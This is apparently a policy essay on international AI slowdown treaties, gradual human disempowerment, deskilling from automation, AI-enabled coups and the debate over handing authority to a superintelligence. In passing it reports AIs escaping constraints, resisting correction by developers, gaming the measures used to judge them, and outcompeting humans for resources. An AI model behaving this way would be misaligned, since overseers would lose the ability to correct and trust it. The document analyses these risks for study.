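Davidson leans towards starting with the reverse of Plan A, freezing chips while software improves slowly. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily and that models which think in readable words may need more chips. However, governments that started this way could add chips later, whereas those that started by adding chips would have to destroy enormously valuable property to change course. This is a good argument for anyone as unsure as Davidson about which route is safer. Plan A lists a version with limits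 on chips among its ideas for further study, and accepts that it would be easier to enforce.

A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion would go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, so that if the deal broke down, everyone would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild them. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then matter more, because everyone else would have few.

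### Whether the two governments would sign

A government would want to know how it could settle disputes under the deal before it let a rival destroy much of its economy. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan barely addresses this. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators approve the method but American regulators object, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until both countries ban it. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Radar can detect a missile launch, but the only sign of a dangerous step in AI might be a disagreement among experts, so each side would also fear that the other might strike for unrelated reasons.

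One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better structure, but that case-by-case bargaining with open research would still improve on the present. That improvement may be real once a deal exists, but the reply doesn't address the worry that the lack of rules would keep governments from signing.

The plan predicts that China will sign because it is behind and would otherwise fall further behind. 1a3orn puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and is not sure that it will grow, or that Chinese leaders would see it as a mortal danger if it did. The author accepted that a small lead would weaken China's reasons to join, but said it would strengthen America's. A deal is therefore least likely if both governments believe they are winning.

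Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise the plan, questions whether the United States and China must race. He expects AI to disrupt both countries long before superintelligence, by sharpening the conflict between American parties and threatening the Communist Party's control over the Chinese population. Leaders who fear these effects may slow down for their own reasons, and experts who treat a race as inevitable may help to cause one. He would build a treaty on existing domestic rules. The plan's defenders answer that the two governments do distrust each other and that a proposal which ignored this would persuade nobody in Washington. Domestic rules could help even if that distrust persists, because a country that already inspects its own companies has less to change when foreign inspectors arrive.

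Ngo also finds it hard to tell which parts of the scenario are hopes and which are forecasts, and the authors say they wish they had separated the two better. Ngo thinks the scenario takes a sudden leap in AI's power too much for granted, when AI has so far changed the world much less than its test scores would suggest. Kokotajlo disputes this last point and counts the use of AI to speed up AI research as an important effect already under way.

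Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist who used to work for the British government, thinks the plan would give states tools for repression. He argues that the monitoring is meant to catch countries that break the deal, not governments that abuse it. He would rather let societies proceed by trial and error, with precautions for a narrow set of risks such as biological weapons. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls much of his criticism a misrepresentation. It says that the plan includes no central planner and that ten extra years would allow more trial and error. It adds that the American government can already take control of companies or block their models, and that open research would let the public see what officials see.

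The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 supports the claim about existing powers. But power over companies is different from routine access to what people tell their AI systems. 1a3orn points out that the plan would cap computing power for fully private use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, or 0.05% of the scenario's total for 2029. An author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. A larger share would reduce the problem, but the deal wouldn't stop the two governments from agreeing to drop the privacy rules later.

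### An algorithm that needs few chips

Limits on chips can prevent dangerous AI only if it needs a lot of them. A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion expects researchers to discover, and probably publish, a learning method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Counting chips would then be of little use in verifying a slowdown. The critic proposes letting only researchers with security clearance see advanced work, placing Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories, and making it a serious crime to spread the results.

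Lukas Finnveden, another participant, asked what would happen after such a discovery if only the two governments knew of it. Each could run the method without the other noticing, so the deal would hold only if both were frightened enough to refrain even while suspecting the other of running it. The critic answered that secrecy would at least gain time. The paper adds that restricting what scientists may say would harm public debate about the risks.

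The strength of this objection depends on how likely such a discovery is. The authors think sudden breakthroughs that need far less computing power than the leading models use have been rare, and another participant estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale. But the past is a limited guide if millions of expert-level AIs are looking for better methods, as they could be under Plan A. The plan would forbid them to do this without permission, and someone would have to enforce that rule.

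Enforcement could be slow even with honest officials. One participant imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper on a new training dataset. Its model seems slightly smarter, though the usual tests don't show it. By the time American regulators have raised the matter, European and American companies have copied the technique, and a president busy with a war has little interest in a small change in a safety score. The participant doubts that regulating algorithms could do more than halve the pace of progress, and has much more confidence in controls on chips and factories.

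### The diplomacy of late 2026

Actual diplomacy is far from either design. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

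Shared alerts could shorten D for accidents that companies are willing to report, but they would not expose a state hiding a project. Guterres's independent oversight could expose one if the inspectors had access to American and Chinese data centres, which only those two governments can grant.

Chinese statements are more encouraging than the list of signatories. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Both treaty designs depend on leaders who believe in the danger, and officials can now cite a Party journal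 when they raise it, though the essay doesn't commit anyone to anything.

However, Chinese trade policy seems to be moving away from open research. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public, but a government that is adding to what its companies may not share abroad seems unlikely to publish nearly all their research soon. The United States restricts chip exports for similar reasons.

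Both governments can work on verification before they settle these questions. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment will take one to two years. That is about as long as Guterres's deadline or somewhat longer, so a treaty signed on time might have to wait for the equipment that would make it credible. American and Chinese engineers could start now by trying to defeat each other's prototypes in a data centre that neither side cares about.

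## Whether people stay able to change course

A law or treaty can give officials the right to stop an AI system, but they may be unable to exercise that right. For example, a health minister could have the legal power to switch off the AI that runs a country's hospitals but have no staff left who know how to run them without it. People have formal control over a decision if it needs their signature, and effective control if they could also understand it, refuse it and cope with the consequences of refusing.

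### A signature that nobody can withhold

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI recommends a decision on every claim and an official has to sign it. The records correctly show that a person approved every decision, but she signs 400 a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each, and a file takes 20 minutes to read. If she rejects a recommendation, she has to write a report that takes an hour, so rejecting 2% of them would fill her eight-hour day. The office has dismissed the caseworkers who decided claims by hand, so when she rejects a recommendation, the claim goes back to the same AI.

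Teaching her more about the AI would not help much, because she would still have no time to refuse a claim and nowhere else to send it. The office could give her effective control by cutting her quota and rehiring some caseworkers. It could then test that control by adding wrong recommendations to her pile and counting how many she stops. The share of recommendations she rejects is a poorer measure, since a low figure could mean the AI is good or she has given up.

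This problem can arise without advanced AI. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a fairly simple computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

Institutions can have the same problem. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) concludes that even if the law limits a superintelligence's authority, a right to override it is not enough if people lack the practical ability to use that right. One of Rost's examples of a weak check is the European Union's "yellow card". If enough national parliaments object that a proposed law should be left to a lower level of government, the European Commission must review the proposal but may keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on collective action by workers.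 The Commission withdrew it, but said the reason was a lack of support among member governments.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose effective control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI ever rebels. Their argument has four premises:

1. These systems serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or striking for example, and partly because they cannot function without human work and consent.
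2. AI can replace people in most of these roles, so the systems will need people less.
3. Competition pushes companies and states to replace people even if many would prefer not to.
4. A loss of influence in one system makes it harder for people to defend their influence in the others.

The conclusion is that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, although each AI does what its operator asks.

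The first premise matters most. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Governments also need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which need their citizens less because they live on income such as oil revenue, and so can more easily ignore them.

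If AI takes people's jobs, an obvious remedy is for the government to pay them an income. Under the fourth premise, this might fail because people would come to depend on the government just as it stops needing their taxes.

People might grow richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose they command 95% of an economy, and AI systems that serve no human customer command the other 5%. If the human part grows by 5% a year and the AI part by 30%, then after 20 years people have about 2.7 times as much as before but only 21% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if the AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

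The evidence from rentier states is mixed. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries as far back as 1800 and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remains one. But its government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, so its example can't show how a government would behave if it needed almost nobody. Norway's history does suggest that people should secure their political rights before the income from AI arrives.

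### Erosion followed by a shock

Society could also become too fragile to survive a crisis. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines accumulative risk as a series of smaller harms that weaken society's resilience until an event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. In the paper's scenario for 2040, fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

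Each harm on this path is recognisable as a harm, and the path ends in a breakdown. Under gradual disempowerment, hospitals, courts and markets may all work better than ever, so the two dangers need different warning systems. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of overseers who each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. These overseers could notice power grids becoming fragile. To notice gradual disempowerment, they would have to track figures such as labour's share of income or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, which could change a lot without any accident.

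One objection to the accumulative account is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere within weeks, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

### Would people resist?

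*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that both accounts leave out how societies react. They describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, and in them people move towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People have organised against technology that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines two decades later. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

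Jedlička expects conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people it has displaced, with different results in America, Europe and China. In the paper, "social singularity" means the point at which the mere expectation of superintelligence provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. This argument is a fair correction to any forecast of a single smooth decline, though Jedlička acknowledges that the paper offers no complete predictive model and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

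The historical examples also support the premise that influence depends on being needed. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI because the studios could not make their shows without them, while the Luddites lost because their employers could replace them. Resistance has the best chance while companies and governments still need people, but a slow, comfortable decline might delay resistance until people are no longer needed. Competition also makes it harder to hold out. Redwood Research notes that not deferring to AIs becomes increasingly uncompetitive as they grow more capable.

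A more hopeful reply is that aligned AI could represent people's interests. Everyone might have an AI delegate that reads draft laws, negotiates contracts and lobbies on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues list such delegates among their own proposals. Delegates would help people understand and keep up with decisions, but would not give anyone else a reason to listen to them. Even a brilliant lawyer can get little for a client nobody needs to bargain with. People would also have to trust delegates whose work they could not check, and the rich might have better ones.

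Law and ownership could preserve some leverage. People who lost their jobs but owned shares in AI companies would still have an income and a vote at shareholder meetings. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so ownership may protect people's comfort better than their power. It also protects only those who own something, and only while courts and police enforce their claims.

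Some remedies would deliberately make government less efficient. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes protected budgets for long-term institutions and a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions themselves, so that they don't lose the ability. In Sahoo's simulation, weaker safeguards, such as a right to contest decisions, move the point of no return from 15–20 years away to 25–35. These figures rest on the model's assumptions, not on observation, so they can't be used to estimate how much time people have. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

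### Dependence and lost skill

Experiments can test whether people who work with automated advice stay able to judge it, which is one part of the argument. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice even when better evidence is available. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, the students using it followed that advice about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

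Experts are better at rejecting wrong AI suggestions, but they still often follow them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

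A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence that skill itself can fade. It followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies. The study measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations without AI. That rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced the AI to 22.4% in the three months after.

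This was an observational study, so something else may have caused the drop. The centres performed many more colonoscopies after they introduced the AI, which could have left the doctors busier or more tired. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, which was below the old rate and suggests that the workload or the patients had changed. The result justifies a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish that using an AI for three months reduced these doctors' skill by a fifth.

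In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant scored an average of 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who let it write the code.

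Another study from that month examined whether assistants weaken people's judgement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. The rate was one in 2,100 for distorting value judgements and one in 6,000 for distorting actions, such as sending an emotional message that Claude had written. These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. Users tended to rate conversations with such potential more highly, so training on user ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers measured the potential for harm and could rarely see what users did next.

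Losing a skill is often harmless, as with mental arithmetic, but it matters when people need the skill to supervise the AI or to manage without it. Aviation has faced this problem for decades. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could weaken pilots' ability to recover from an emergency. Hospitals could similarly schedule some examinations without AI, but doctors might then miss growths that the AI would have caught.

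### When a few people keep control

A few people could also take all the influence from everyone else. *Alignment to Evil* points out that an organisation that built an aligned superintelligence could choose the system's goals, and that everyone else would suffer if the organisation chose selfishly. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first very powerful systems will take orders, and notes that people in charge of AI projects like power.

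An AI-enabled seizure of power could happen within days and would leave someone in charge whom nobody can remove, whereas gradual disempowerment may leave nobody in charge. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed many helpers, and some of them refused. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Large plots are also hard to hide. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing a plot, one that needs 1,000 people has a 0.004% chance of staying secret (0.99^1000). If obedient machines replace all but ten of those people, the chance rises to 90%.

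An AI that obeys every order is easy to correct, but it would also help with a coup if ordered to. One that acts on its own values might refuse, but it might also resist correction by its developers. A possible compromise is an AI that declines clearly illegal orders but never resists shutdown or retraining. Outside auditors would still have to check that nobody had trained it to make a secret exception for one person. Giving everyone an obedient AI may not solve the problem either. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that once many groups have systems able to improve themselves, whoever attacks first would probably win.

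### Why a smooth transition might still end badly

Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, makes a more pessimistic argument in *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*. Arnold grants several optimistic assumptions: superintelligence has a moderate chance of being somewhat nice, and developers learn useful lessons from experiments on nearly human-level AI, keep some control over stronger systems, and build defences that stop any AI from suddenly racing ahead. But in this scenario, nobody fully solves alignment before groups of powerful, partly aligned AIs dominate the solar system.

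Even then, Arnold tentatively guesses that most biological humans will die or die out within 10 to 80 years, and probably well before 80, because of natural selection among AIs. Some AIs will try harder than others to acquire resources, and will build successors that do the same. This may do little harm while the solar system has plenty of unclaimed matter and energy. Once those run out, AIs that don't spend resources on protecting people will outcompete those that do.

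Suppose 1% of AIs are "grabby" in this sense, and the resources they control grow by 10% more per generation than those of the others. They would control half of all resources after about 48 generations, or 11 months if a new generation appeared every week.

The nicer AIs might see this coming and agree to prevent it. Arnold counts that as a solution, but only if they act early, because in one year AIs might do hundreds or thousands of years' worth of thinking and produce many generations of successors. In the example, the grabby AIs would still control less than 3% after ten weeks, so the others would have time to stop them if they were watching. AIs can also check that a copy is identical to the original, which living things can't do. This prevents values from drifting between copies, but not between one design and the next.

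Other critics think people should solve the problems they can see rather than try to secure the distant future. Nobody who saw the first steam engines in 1712 could have planned a path to a permanently good world, and a drastic attempt might have done great harm. An authority strong enough to police every AI forever would be an extreme concentration of power. Arnold agrees that the safeguard would need extraordinary power and the judgement to leave worthwhile changes alone, and offers no plan for building it. Arnold's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about competition between AIs than as a case for any particular remedy.

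### Could a superintelligence have legitimate authority?

A superintelligence is the most likely candidate for such a safeguard, and some people would welcome one. "Handover" means giving AI control over humanity's future direction, which goes much further than letting AIs do safety research. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that are aligned, coherent and well tested, and whose values change as they reflect. According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Scott Alexander would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction for humanity, if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

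Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish this, and that most of humanity has never consented to such a regime. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people who work on AI safety support handover, but one observer's estimate should carry little weight. Amodei recently denied that he or Anthropic supports handover, but Williams thinks Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies don't want a handover but have no better plan. He considers the alternatives he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence.

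Rost thinks the most promising path to legitimate AI authority comes from Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do better at what they already have reason to do. People need to be able to judge the authority's record, though they don't need to understand its reasoning. They can judge a central bank by comparing inflation with the target. But a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could learn to influence the measures people use to judge it.

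Two other philosophers give reasons to reject a superintelligence's authority even if it rules well. David Estlund argues that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By that standard, people would be unfree under a benevolent superintelligence they could not challenge.

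Since these theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, a superintelligence may fail their tests by definition. Rost replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions. For instance, central banks largely pass on accountability, while a secret algorithm that advises judges on sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. The tests could still be biased against a superintelligence, even though these results show that they aren't biased against every unelected authority. Rost accepts part of the objection and concludes that philosophers need new theories of justification and of freedom for when citizens cannot follow their ruler's reasoning.

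A referendum would answer part of Teslo's objection about consent, but people born afterwards would not have consented. Ordinary constitutions also bind later generations, but those generations can at least amend them. The limited arrangement that Rost examines would therefore require people to renew the AI's authority at regular intervals. After 30 years of AI government, voters could be like the official in the benefits office, free to refuse but with nobody else able to do the work. A renewal vote would give them a real choice only if they had kept enough trained people and working institutions to govern themselves as soon as they voted no.
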